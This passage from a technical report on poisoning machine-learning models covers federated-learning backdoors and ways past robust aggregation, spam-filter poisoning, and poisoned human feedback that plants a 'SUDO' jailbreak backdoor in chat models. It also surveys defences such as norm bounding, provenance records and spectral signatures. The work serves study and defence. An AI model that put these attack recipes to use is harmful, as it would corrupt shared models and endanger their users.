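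The tenth participant is an attacker who has trained a backdoored version of the model in which the parameter is 6. If the attacker sends the actual change, 1, the average change is 0.1 and the parameter becomes 5.1, so averaging removes most of the backdoor. If the attacker sends 10 instead, the average change is 1 and the parameter becomes 6.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues call this model replacement. In their version of the method, the server adds up the changes and multiplies the total by $\eta/N$, where $N$ is the number of participants in the whole system and $\eta$ is a step size. To replace the current parameters $\theta_t$ with a backdoored set $\theta^*$, the attacker therefore sends

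$$\tilde u=\frac{N}{\eta}\,(\theta^*-\theta_t).$$

An attacker who does not know $N/\eta$ can try a larger factor each round and then test the shared model for the backdoor. Factors below $N/\eta$ also gave good results.

### Green cars and pasta from Astoria

The image experiment used CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 100 participants, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall. These triggers occur in ordinary photographs, so the attacker doesn't have to put a sticker on the car or alter the input.

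A single attacker taking part in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent without reducing accuracy on other images. The rate then gradually fell as honest participants continued training. Data poisoning alone, in which the attacker trained on the same mislabelled cars but did not scale up the update, failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

The next-word experiment used 83,293 Reddit users as participants and picked 100 per round. The attacker chose how the model should end certain sentences, such as completing "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". An advertiser could use such a backdoor to promote a brand. In a single round, one attacker planted ten of these sentences, each with a success rate of at least 90 percent, while reducing the model's ordinary accuracy by less than 1 percent.

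An attacker who controls several participants can repeat the attack. In the image experiment, controlling 1 percent of participants worked as well as poisoning the data of 20 percent. In the next-word experiment, 8 of about 80,000 users were enough for an average success rate of 50 percent over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more users, though the paper gives the number as 400 in its introduction and as 2.5 percent, or about 2,000, in its results.

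Backdoors planted early in training soon disappeared, because updates from honest participants were still large and overwrote them. Those planted when the model had almost finished learning lasted much longer. Many federated systems keep training while people use them, so an attacker can wait until the model reaches that stage.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Averaging the updates lets one participant move the result as far as they like. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the same is true of any rule that adds them up with fixed weights. Researchers have therefore proposed other rules, known as robust aggregation.

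Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied two rules that treat each parameter separately. The first takes the median, which for the ten updates in the example averages the two middle values, 0 and 0.1, to give 0.05. The second, the trimmed mean, discards an equal number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. Discarding one at each end removes 10 and −0.4, and the remaining eight also average 0.05. Under either rule, the parameter becomes 5.05 instead of 6.

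Krum, the rule Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one participant's whole update. To guard against up to $f$ attackers among $n$ participants, the server adds up the distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. With one attacker among ten participants, each total covers seven neighbours. It is 1.6 for the update at 0 and 69.3 for the one at 10, so Krum would choose an honest update near zero.

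Norm bounding is simpler. The server shrinks any update $u$ that is longer than a limit $\tau$:

$$u \;\rightarrow\; u\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert u\rVert}\Big).$$

With a limit of 0.5, the attacker's 10 counts as 0.5 and the average change is 0.05.

All four rules work well against one very large update, but several attackers can send small, identical ones. Suppose the attacker also controls the participants who sent −0.4 and 0.4, and has all three send 0.3. The ten updates are now −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and none of the attacker's values is larger than the largest honest one.

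| Rule | Change when one attacker sends 10 | Change when three attackers send 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.05 (one value removed at each end) | 0.15 (three removed at each end) |
| Krum | Between −0.1 and 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Norm bounding at 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The seven honest updates average zero, so any change in the last column comes from the attackers. The median and the trimmed mean now do worse than the plain average, and Krum picks the attackers' value because it favours updates that are close to others, and theirs are identical. The attackers can repeat this in every round, although honest participants will start to pull the parameter back as it moves away from 5.

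*A Little Is Enough* (2019) used this idea to defeat the defences of its time. The attackers estimate the honest average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each parameter from their own data, then all send $\mu+z\sigma$ for a small $z$. A shift that looks harmless in one parameter adds up over many. If each of a million parameters moves by 0.15, the model moves a distance of $0.15\cdot\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=150$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) likewise notes that the worst-case error of the median and the trimmed mean can grow with the square root of the number of parameters, and proposes estimators that avoid this growth.

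The median can fail even when the attackers' values are easy to spot. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1 but the median of all five values is −0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Krum has also done badly in experiments. In a test with ten participants in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), it chose the one attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the backdoored model still performed well on its ordinary task.

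No rule can remove the attackers' influence completely. Yin and colleagues proved that, for a well-behaved class of learning problems, the error in the parameters cannot be lower than about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big),$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here $m$ is the number of participants, $n$ is now the number of examples each one holds, and $\alpha$ is the share who are malicious. With 400 participants and 5 percent malicious, both terms in the brackets are 0.05. With 40,000 participants, the second term falls to 0.005, but the first stays at 0.05 if the attackers' share is unchanged. Recruiting more participants then brings little further improvement.

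### Honest participants with unusual data

Yin and colleagues' proofs assume that all participants' data come from the same distribution. In practice, a teenager and a lawyer type different things, and a children's hospital sees different patients from a cancer clinic. Learning from such differences is the main reason to include many participants, but the differences can also make honest updates look suspicious.

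To measure this, Bagdasaryan and colleagues took an image model that was already 91 percent accurate and trained it for another 100 rounds with no attacker. Of the 100 participants, 28 returned a model at least once that was only 10 percent accurate, no better than guessing, because their local data contained too few examples of some categories. A server that rejected inaccurate updates would have excluded each of these 28 participants at least once.

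Robust aggregation has a similar drawback. Suppose two of ten keyboard users write a dialect word that the others never use. The other eight send no change to the parameters for that word, so the median change is zero and the model never learns the word. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their next-word model without attackers, it reached 16.2 percent accuracy with a median-based rule, compared with 19.3 percent with averaging.

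Some newer defences try to limit the harm from false alarms. *FedSurrogate* (2026) replaces only the layers of a suspicious participant's model that are most likely to contain a backdoor, using the same layers from the most similar trusted participant. It keeps the rest of the model rather than excluding the participant, so an honest participant flagged by mistake would still contribute something.

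Another defence, FLTrust, compares updates with one computed on a small clean dataset that the server holds. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) is a demonstration in which participants train a shared model on their own drawings. Based on simulations, it predicts that with plain averaging, one person who mislabels drawings will have little effect, but a group that relabels most of the drawings in one class will change the model's answer within a few rounds. FLTrust should suppress these attacks unless every participant relabels the same class.

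### Secure aggregation

To compute a median or run Krum, the server has to see each participant's update. But updates can reveal the data they were computed from. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model with separate parameters for each word. Training changes only the parameters for words the user has typed, so anyone who sees the update can identify those words.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives values that look random, but the secret numbers cancel when it adds all the values. In the earlier example, the server could calculate only the total of the ten updates, which is 10. The total would be the same whether one participant had sent 10 or all ten had sent 1, so the server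 could not calculate the median from it.

The server could collect unprotected updates, but then participants would have to trust it with their data. *Hear No Evil* (2025) suggests that this may be less dangerous than it sounds. It found that a dishonest server cannot manipulate the shared model to extract participants' data both effectively and secretly, and it proposes a simple check that participants can run before training. The result does not cover a server that only studies the updates it receives, since that leaves participants nothing to detect.

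In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues described checking updates inside secure aggregation as a difficult open problem. Zero-knowledge proofs partly solve this problem. Each participant proves that the length of its hidden update is within an agreed limit, and the server rejects any update without a valid proof. RoFL, a 2021 system from ETH Zurich, combines such proofs with secure aggregation. With a limit of 0.5, the three participants who sent 0.3 could produce a valid proof, but the attacker who wanted to send 10 could not.

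Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested attackers who keep their updates within a size limit. These attackers train the backdoored model as usual, then scale its update up to that limit. With 5 attackers among the 100 participants in a round, the backdoor worked 50 percent of the time, and the attackers' updates looked normal in size.

Differential privacy also limits each participant's influence, by shrinking large updates and adding random noise to the average. The server doesn't have to examine updates for signs of an attack. In rounds of 1,000 participants, the backdoor still worked for some sentences when 5 percent of the participants were attackers. Tighter limits and more noise stopped the backdoor but made the model much less accurate at its ordinary task.

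Institutions could also share prototypes, which summarise how the model represents each class, instead of updates. The system in *PPFPL* (2025) does this, and looks for poisoned prototypes while trying to keep all of them private. Prototypes are harder to turn back into training data than gradients are, but the paper cites an attack that has done it. Trusted hardware could also attest that a participant ran the agreed program, but not that its data had not been poisoned.

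### How many participants an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of them at Google, objected that most research on these attacks assumed far too many attackers. Studies often had 20 to 50 percent of participants acting maliciously. Gboard had about a billion installations, so even 25 percent would mean 250 million phones. The researchers considered 0.1 percent a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01 percent for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device to change the update itself.

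For Gboard, 0.01 percent would still be 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to modify the phones' software and avoid Google's abuse checks. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with such a network could make money more directly, such as through bank fraud.

They tested attacks designed to reduce accuracy in general, using plain averaging. The table shows the results from the paper's introduction.

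| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of participants | Model poisoning by 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper's results section gives different figures for FEMNIST, with accuracy falling by about 5 percentage points under data poisoning and 2 under model poisoning. The CIFAR-10 result is also hard to interpret, because those experiments normally had 1,000 participants, and 0.01 percent of 1,000 is less than one. The findings for robust rules are clearer. With norm bounding, a trimmed mean or a variant of Krum, no attack at these realistic shares reduced accuracy by more than about 1 percentage point. Norm bounding, which needs the least computation, did as well as the others. Limiting how many examples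 each participant could contribute also made data poisoning much less effective.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness to random selection of participants. If 0.01 percent of participants are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, as in their FEMNIST tests, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But they note that real systems may pick up to 5,000 per round, in which case about 39 percent of rounds would include one. With plain averaging, a single attacker can wreck the model in any of those rounds. The argument that realistic systems are safe therefore depends heavily on those systems using norm bounding or a similar defense, but the paper says deployed systems used only plain averaging.

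The objection also has little bearing on backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks on general accuracy, and they acknowledge that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. The 8 Reddit users in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack were 0.01 percent of the total, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. However, that attack, too, was on plain averaging. Against clipping and noise, the attackers needed to be about 5 percent of the participants in a round, far more than they could expect if they controlled only 0.01 percent of all participants.

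Researchers still disagree about how realistic these attacks are. *BadSampler* (2024) treats up to 10 percent malicious participants as practical for data poisoning, a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit. By contrast, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement effective but less realistic, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as training continues. What is realistic depends heavily on how easily an attacker can create fake participants, which Shejwalkar and colleagues assume the service provider already prevents.

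In a small consortium, attackers cannot make up as little as 0.01 percent of the participants. If ten hospitals train a model together, one dishonest hospital is 10 percent of the participants, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a dishonest hospital unlikely because the members sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their systems. They therefore tested only poisoned records from a small share of the patients or customers, and these had no effect even with plain averaging. That result is reassuring about patients who falsify their records, but the researchers offer only an argument, not an experiment, for the claim that no hospital would send a malicious update. A dishonest employee with access to the training software could send one without the hospital's consent.

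### Poisoning that exposes other participants' data

Participants join a federated system to keep their data private, but poisoning can undermine that too. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) showed that one malicious participant could make a shared language model reveal records that only another participant held.

Suppose an honest company trains the model on employee records that include Social Security numbers. The attacker knows the layout of the records but none of the numbers. They write decoy records with the same layout and random numbers, and train their copy of the model to make those numbers less likely, by minimising

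$$\sum_{\text{ordinary examples}} L\;-\;\alpha\sum_{\text{decoys}} L.$$

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the decoys, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The honest company's training lowers the loss on the real number. The probabilities of all possible numbers must add up to one, so making the wrong ones less likely leaves more probability for the right one. The model memorises the real number, and the attacker can recover it by giving the finished model the beginning of the record.

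In federated tests with one malicious participant, the attack recovered up to 100 percent of the secrets from language models and up to 86 percent from models that handle both images and text. The server weights updates by dataset size, which limits the attack. If the attacker holds a tenth of the data, $\alpha$ has only a tenth of its effect on the shared model. The attack also depends on the honest participant taking part in the right rounds.

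Secure aggregation does not prevent this leak, because the secret comes out through the finished model. Secure aggregation also hides the update that caused the leak. Differential privacy stopped the models from writing out the secrets, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them if the service revealed the model's loss on text they submitted. They tried many candidate numbers and looked for one with a much lower loss than similar numbers. This worked at noise levels that kept the model useful, and adding enough noise to prevent it made the model substantially worse.

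## Spam filters and chatbots that learn from their users

An attacker may be able to poison a spam filter just by sending email, without having to join the system as in federated learning, because filters often retrain on the mail they receive. Spammers keep changing their messages, so a filter that stopped learning would gradually get worse. Some chatbots also learn from their users' conversations or from the ratings users give their answers. Training for these systems is ongoing, and much of the data comes from email senders and chatbot users.

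### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, learned by counting how many spam and legitimate emails contained each word. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker who supplied 1 percent of the training mail could make the filter practically useless.

Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ the numbers that contain the word $w$. The raw score of the word is

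$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

It is 0 for a word that appears only in legitimate mail and 1 for a word that appears only in spam. A word seen once or twice is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value $x$:

$$f(w)=\frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x+\frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w),$$

where $N(w)$ is the number of training emails containing the word and $s$ sets the strength of the pull. To judge a new email, the filter takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats an email as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

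Suppose the training set has 5,000 emails of each kind, with $s=1$ and $x=0.5$. A supplier's name appears in 20 legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0.02. An attacker then sends 101 emails containing the name, and the filter learns from them as spam. The name's raw score becomes (101/5,101) / (101/5,101 + 20/5,000), or 0.83, and its adjusted score is also 0.83. A common word's score changes much less. If "meeting" appears in 2,000 legitimate emails and 200 spam emails, adding it to the same 101 emails raises its score only from 0.09 to 0.13. If only these two words counted in an email, its score would rise from 0.01 to 0.46, so the filter would no longer accept it as legitimate.

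The attack emails make up 1 percent of the training mail but 83 percent of the emails containing the supplier's name. They are spam and are labeled as spam, so an administrator who checked every label would find no mistakes.

### Dictionary attacks and focused attacks

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put a whole dictionary into each email. Nelson and colleagues tried a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups, which included slang and misspellings. They trained the SpamBayes filter on 10,000 emails from a public collection based on the mail of the energy company Enron. With the Usenet list, 101 attack emails made the filter misclassify 36 percent of legitimate mail. The attacker hopes users will tire of searching for lost messages and turn the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

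Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that describing the attack as 1 percent of the messages makes it look smaller than it was. When the Usenet emails made up 2 percent of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A limit on the length of training emails would have made the attack much harder.

A focused attack uses far fewer words. A contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid can send the customer spam that names the rival, its products and its employees. In one test, the researchers added 300 such emails to 5,000 ordinary ones. They report this as 16 percent of the training mail, but it is 6 percent. An attacker who guessed 30 percent of the words in the target email changed its classification 60 percent of the time. The test covered just 20 target emails, so the exact rate is uncertain.

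The researchers also tested the early sanitisation method mentioned at the start of the report, which rejects training examples that lower accuracy. They trained small filters with and without each suspect email and counted the mistakes on 50 other messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. The method therefore caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam emails. It could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, because the 50 messages did not include the email the attack was meant to block, which had not arrived yet.

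Adjusting the thresholds to fit the poisoned scores worked less well. The filter stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all spam in the "unsure" category even when attack emails made up only 1 percent of the mail.

### Gmail, Tay and VirusTotal

Nelson and colleagues poisoned their own copy of a filter, while *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes attempts to poison one in use. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

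These attackers supplied false labels, whereas the SpamBayes attack used correct ones. Bursztein's account is good evidence that spammers tried to poison the filter's training. He does not say how many of the false reports Google trained on, or whether Gmail let more spam through afterwards.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is often cited as an example of successful poisoning, on much weaker evidence. Microsoft launched it on Twitter in March 2016, and Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within 24 hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the case as data poisoning. According to its entry, users made Tay repeat whatever they typed with the command "repeat after me", which skewed its training data until it used offensive language unprompted.

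A chatbot can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. In a statement reported in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a feature than retraining. eWeek adds that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive messages of its own. Retraining could explain this change, but so could storing conversations and drawing on them in later replies, which would leave the model's parameters unchanged. Fortune reported that Tay would record its conversations to adapt its language to particular people.

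An earlier copy of MITRE's entry on Tay, in *Case Studies Page*, cites only a magazine article and Microsoft's 2016 apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. Tay's repetition of abusive messages is well documented, but it has only been asserted that Microsoft's software retrained Tay on them. To establish poisoning, someone would need records of that retraining during those hours, or a comparison of the model before and after.

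The third case concerns VirusTotal, a website that accepts suspicious files from anyone and scans them with many companies' antivirus programs. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they found that someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite the code of one sample into many variants, then uploaded them within a short time. The variants shared 74 to 98 percent of their code and had all been compiled at the same moment.

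According to MITRE ATLAS, several antivirus companies began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files would not run. The entry concludes that they poisoned the data used to train models to recognise the family. Companies may plausibly have trained on the files, since security firms train on shared samples. But a program that had never trained on them might also have flagged them, because they were so similar to real ransomware. The accounts show that misleading files entered a shared collection with a ransomware label, but they do not identify any model retrained on those files or measure any damage.

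### Poisoned ratings

Developers of language models collect judgments as well as text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described earlier for InstructGPT, a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and its scores then guide the training of the language model. If $r$ is the reward model's score, its loss on one comparison is

$$L=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}.$$

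Suppose the reward model gives a refusal a score of 2 and a harmful answer a score of 0. If an honest rater prefers the refusal, the loss is 0.13. If a malicious rater prefers the harmful answer, the loss is 2.13 and the gradient is about seven times as large. A rating that contradicts what the model has learned therefore has more influence than one that confirms it.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied a rater who writes harmful prompts ending in the trigger "SUDO" and always picks the more harmful answer. The rater can only choose between answers, not write them. They simulated this attack with a public set of ratings from Anthropic, adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping their preferred and rejected answers. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

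Poisoning 0.5 percent of the ratings, or 212 conversations, was enough to corrupt the reward model. With the trigger present, its smaller version scored the safe answer higher only 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent without poisoning. The final chat model was much harder to corrupt.

| Share of ratings poisoned | Reward model prefers the safe answer, ordinary prompts | Reward model prefers the safe answer, prompts with trigger | Backdoor in the chat model |
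|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | Only with a second round of training or a single topic |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, and stronger |

Five percent is about 2,100 conversations, and Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning that many might be impractical for a real attacker. They suspected that the training tolerates some false ratings because it already has to handle disagreement among honest raters. When the attack succeeded, the trigger worked even on harmful subjects that the poisoned prompts had not covered, and answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as safe as before.

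The study assumed that one person both writes the prompt and rates the answers, that nobody checks the ratings, and that the developer reuses the same prompts in both stages. It did not test whether a larger dataset would require more poisoned ratings. The 250-document experiments discussed earlier suggest that the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the dataset, but they involved a different kind of training.

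Developers can vet paid raters, who are a limited group, but providers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. These users cannot insert text into the training data directly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a way around this restriction. The attacker writes a prompt containing a question that they want the model to answer wrongly for future users, and asks the model to flip a coin and give a true answer for heads and a false one for tails. The attacker then upvotes the false answer whenever it appears.

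The coin flip makes the ratings more effective. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$. The attacker can upvote it in a share $p$ of attempts, and in a simple model of the training each upvote raises the answer's score in proportion to $1-p$. The average effect of an attempt is then proportional to

$$p(1-p),$$

which is 0.25 when $p$ is one half but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. An answer the model almost never gives offers little to upvote, and one it nearly always gives has little left to learn.

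Hillel and colleagues used the method to teach models with 7 billion parameters false financial news, insecure programming habits and details about a fictional animal called a wag. They report that a few hundred interactions were enough and that general ability hardly changed. To test how much an attacker could change a model through ratings in the best case, they also put 200 poisoned examples directly into a training set of 2,000. The model then chose the false statement in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93 percent of open answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.2 to 62.9 percent.

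A tenth of the training data is a large share for one user of a popular chatbot to supply. The invented animal, the wag, was also an easy target because no correct text existed to contradict the false claims. Still, the experiments show that ratings can change what a model states as fact. Providers had tended to regard changes in tone as the main effect.

Some harmful ratings come from users who are not trying to change the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user got around a chatbot's safety training and then praised the answers it gave. A chatbot that learned from praise would become more likely to give such answers, whatever the user intended.

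### Safeguards for repeated retraining

A customer who trains a model once can inspect the dataset, record its hash and refuse any later change. A spam filter that keeps learning soon replaces the inspected data with new emails. If it trains on the latest 10,000 emails and receives 1,000 a day, none of the inspected emails remain after ten days. Attackers can also watch how the filter responds and adjust what they send. MITRE ATLAS therefore recommends repeatedly sanitising the data for models that learn while in use.

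Limiting how much each user can contribute prevents one account from dominating the data. Suppose 1,000 honest users each submit 10 reports and an attacker submits 5,000. The attacker supplies a third of the data, but a limit of 10 reports per user cuts that to 0.1 percent. Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. If the second report counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the attacker's 5,000 reports count for about three times as much as an honest user's 10. Neither rule helps much against someone with 500 fake accounts, and Bursztein notes that such limits have helped create a market for fake accounts. Against a dictionary attack, the limit would also have to cover the number of words, because 101 emails could come from 101 senders.

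Delaying retraining gives the provider time to find fake accounts and discard their reports before the model learns from them. McAfee's researchers recognised the VirusTotal variants partly because so many had arrived at once with the same compile time, and a provider that waited for such an investigation before retraining could have excluded them. But if the provider waits a week, the filter also takes a week longer to learn about new kinds of spam.

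Before releasing a retrained filter, the provider can run it alongside the old one on the same mail and compare their decisions. This can miss gradual poisoning. If an alarm sounds when more than 1 percent of decisions change, an attacker who changes 0.5 percent a week never triggers it, but could change up to 10 percent in 20 weeks. Bursztein recommends also testing every version on a "golden dataset", a set of carefully checked examples that the filter must classify correctly. The set stays the same, so the test shows small losses in accuracy as they add up.

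The fixed test set must be kept separate from users' reports, or attackers could poison it too. It also needs occasional new examples, because an old set is a poor measure of how well the filter handles new spam. The test would catch a filter that lost 36 percent of legitimate mail, but it would miss one that blocked only a rival's bid unless the set happened to include a similar email. The accuracy-based defence failed against focused attacks for the same reason.

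If poisoned data gets through, the provider can return to an earlier checkpoint. Suppose it saves one each week and discovers in week 10 that an attack began in week 6. It can restore the version from the end of week 5, delete the attacker's examples from the stored data so that they don't corrupt the model again at the next retraining, and retrain on the remaining later data. The provider therefore needs to record what data each version learned from and who supplied it, and to estimate correctly when the attack began.

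Poisoning is unusually easy to undo in SpamBayes, because the filter learns only by counting. Subtracting the 101 attack emails from its totals returns the supplier's name to a score of exactly 0.02 and keeps everything the filter has learned from other mail since the attack. A neural network mixes the effects of all its examples in the same parameters, so its developer usually has to return to a clean checkpoint and retrain from there.

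## Trials of data filtering and monitoring during training

Returning to a clean checkpoint helps only if the developer discovers the poison. Developers can look for it in the data before training, in how the model learns during training, and in the finished model. Researchers have tried methods at every stage, mostly on small image datasets they had poisoned themselves so they could count how much of the poison each method found. Several methods removed nearly all the poison from the attacks they were designed to stop, but did much worse against later attacks. The filtering trials described here each used fewer than 200,000 examples, a tiny fraction of the size of a web dataset.

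### Provenance records

A provenance record lists where each example came from, when it was collected and what has changed since. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends keeping the record in a signed database that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The developer checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops to audit the data if the check fails.

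Like the hashes discussed earlier, the record exposes later changes but not data that was poisoned on arrival. It becomes more useful once someone has found some of the poisoned data. Suppose a developer discovers 30 poisoned pages and learns from the record that all of them came from domains that changed owners in the same month. The developer can examine every other page from those domains and may find another 220. The record should also include the order of the training examples, because a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by reordering clean data.

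### Outlier removal

The simplest filters remove examples that lie far from the others with the same label. In the earlier example with two classes of numbers, the clean points in class A were 0, 1 and 2, and the attacker added one at 17. The median of the four is 1.5. A filter that removes any point more than 4.5 away from the median would delete the point at 17 and keep the rest.

The same filter fails against the attacker who adds four correctly labelled points at 4.9. The median of class A is now 4.9, so all four poisoned points lie on it. The filter deletes the clean point at 0, which is the only one more than 4.5 from the median.

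Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, used this kind of clustering against several common filters. They also built the filter into the attacker's optimisation problem. If $F$ is the set of examples that the filter accepts, the attacker solves

$$\max_{P\subset F}\; G\big(\hat\theta(D\cup P)\big),$$

which is the poisoner's problem from the start of the report with one added condition. The filters looked for examples with distant neighbours, a high training loss or an unusual position relative to the main directions of variation. With 3 percent poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3 to 24 percent and a film-review classifier's error from 12 to 29 percent. The same filters stopped older attacks that had not taken them into account.

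These were simple classifiers, and the attacks aimed to cause as many errors as possible. A developer with a trusted test set would notice an error rate of 24 percent even if the filter had flagged nothing. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict numbers in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. They found that filters can miss poisoned data designed to look normal, and sometimes leave the model worse than it would be without a filter.

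### Spectral signatures

A filter that examines pixels is unlikely to find a trigger made of a single pixel. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that poisoned images stand out much more clearly in the internal activations of a model trained on them than in the pixels themselves. The model has to detect the trigger to produce the false label, so its later layers amplify that signal.

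Their method first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, it then takes the list of numbers $R(x_i)$ that a late layer computes for each example and subtracts the average list, $\bar R$. It finds the direction $v$ in which these lists vary most, and gives each example the score

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch.

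Suppose the late layer computes only two numbers, and ten images have the label "speed limit". Four clean images are at (1, 0) and four at (−1, 0). Two stop signs with a sticker and a false label are at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). Relative to this average, the clean images are at (1, −1) and (−1, −1), and the poisoned ones are at (0, 4). The squared values add up to 8 for the first number and 40 for the second, so the main direction of variation is along the second number. Squaring the second number gives each clean image a score of 1 and each poisoned one a score of 16.

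If the model had responded only weakly to the sticker, the poisoned images might be at (0, 1.5). The squared values for the second number would add up to just 3.6, so the main direction would be the first number. The clean images would all score 1 and both poisoned images would score 0, so the filter would delete only clean images.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method separates the two groups if the distance between their averages is at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poisoned examples under that label and $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the spread within each group. This threshold is about 8 times $\sigma$ when 10 percent of the examples are poisoned and 77 times $\sigma$ when 0.1 percent are. The method can work at shorter distances, as it does in the first example, but the formula indicates why smaller amounts of poison are harder to find.

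The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, by adding 250 or 500 marked images of something else to one label. In 9 of the 16 main runs, the filter removed every poisoned image. It did worst on planes marked with a grey pixel and labelled "bird", leaving 57 of 250 in the training data. Even in that run, retraining after filtering cut the trigger's success rate on planes from 74.2 percent to 2.0 percent. A network trained on clean data would have classified 1.2 percent of those marked planes as birds.

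To use the filter, the developer has to guess the largest number of poisoned examples any label might contain. The filter then deletes 1.5 times that number of examples from every label, because the attacker could have chosen any of them. With a guess of 500, it deletes 7,500 of 50,500 images to remove at most 500 poisoned ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall in these tests, but the developer had to train the model twice.

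Researchers still use this score. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code. Every attack tested on these models succeeded 100 percent of the time, even with 1 percent of the data poisoned. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the unsquared projection and flags examples whose values are far above the average.

### SAGE and verified examples

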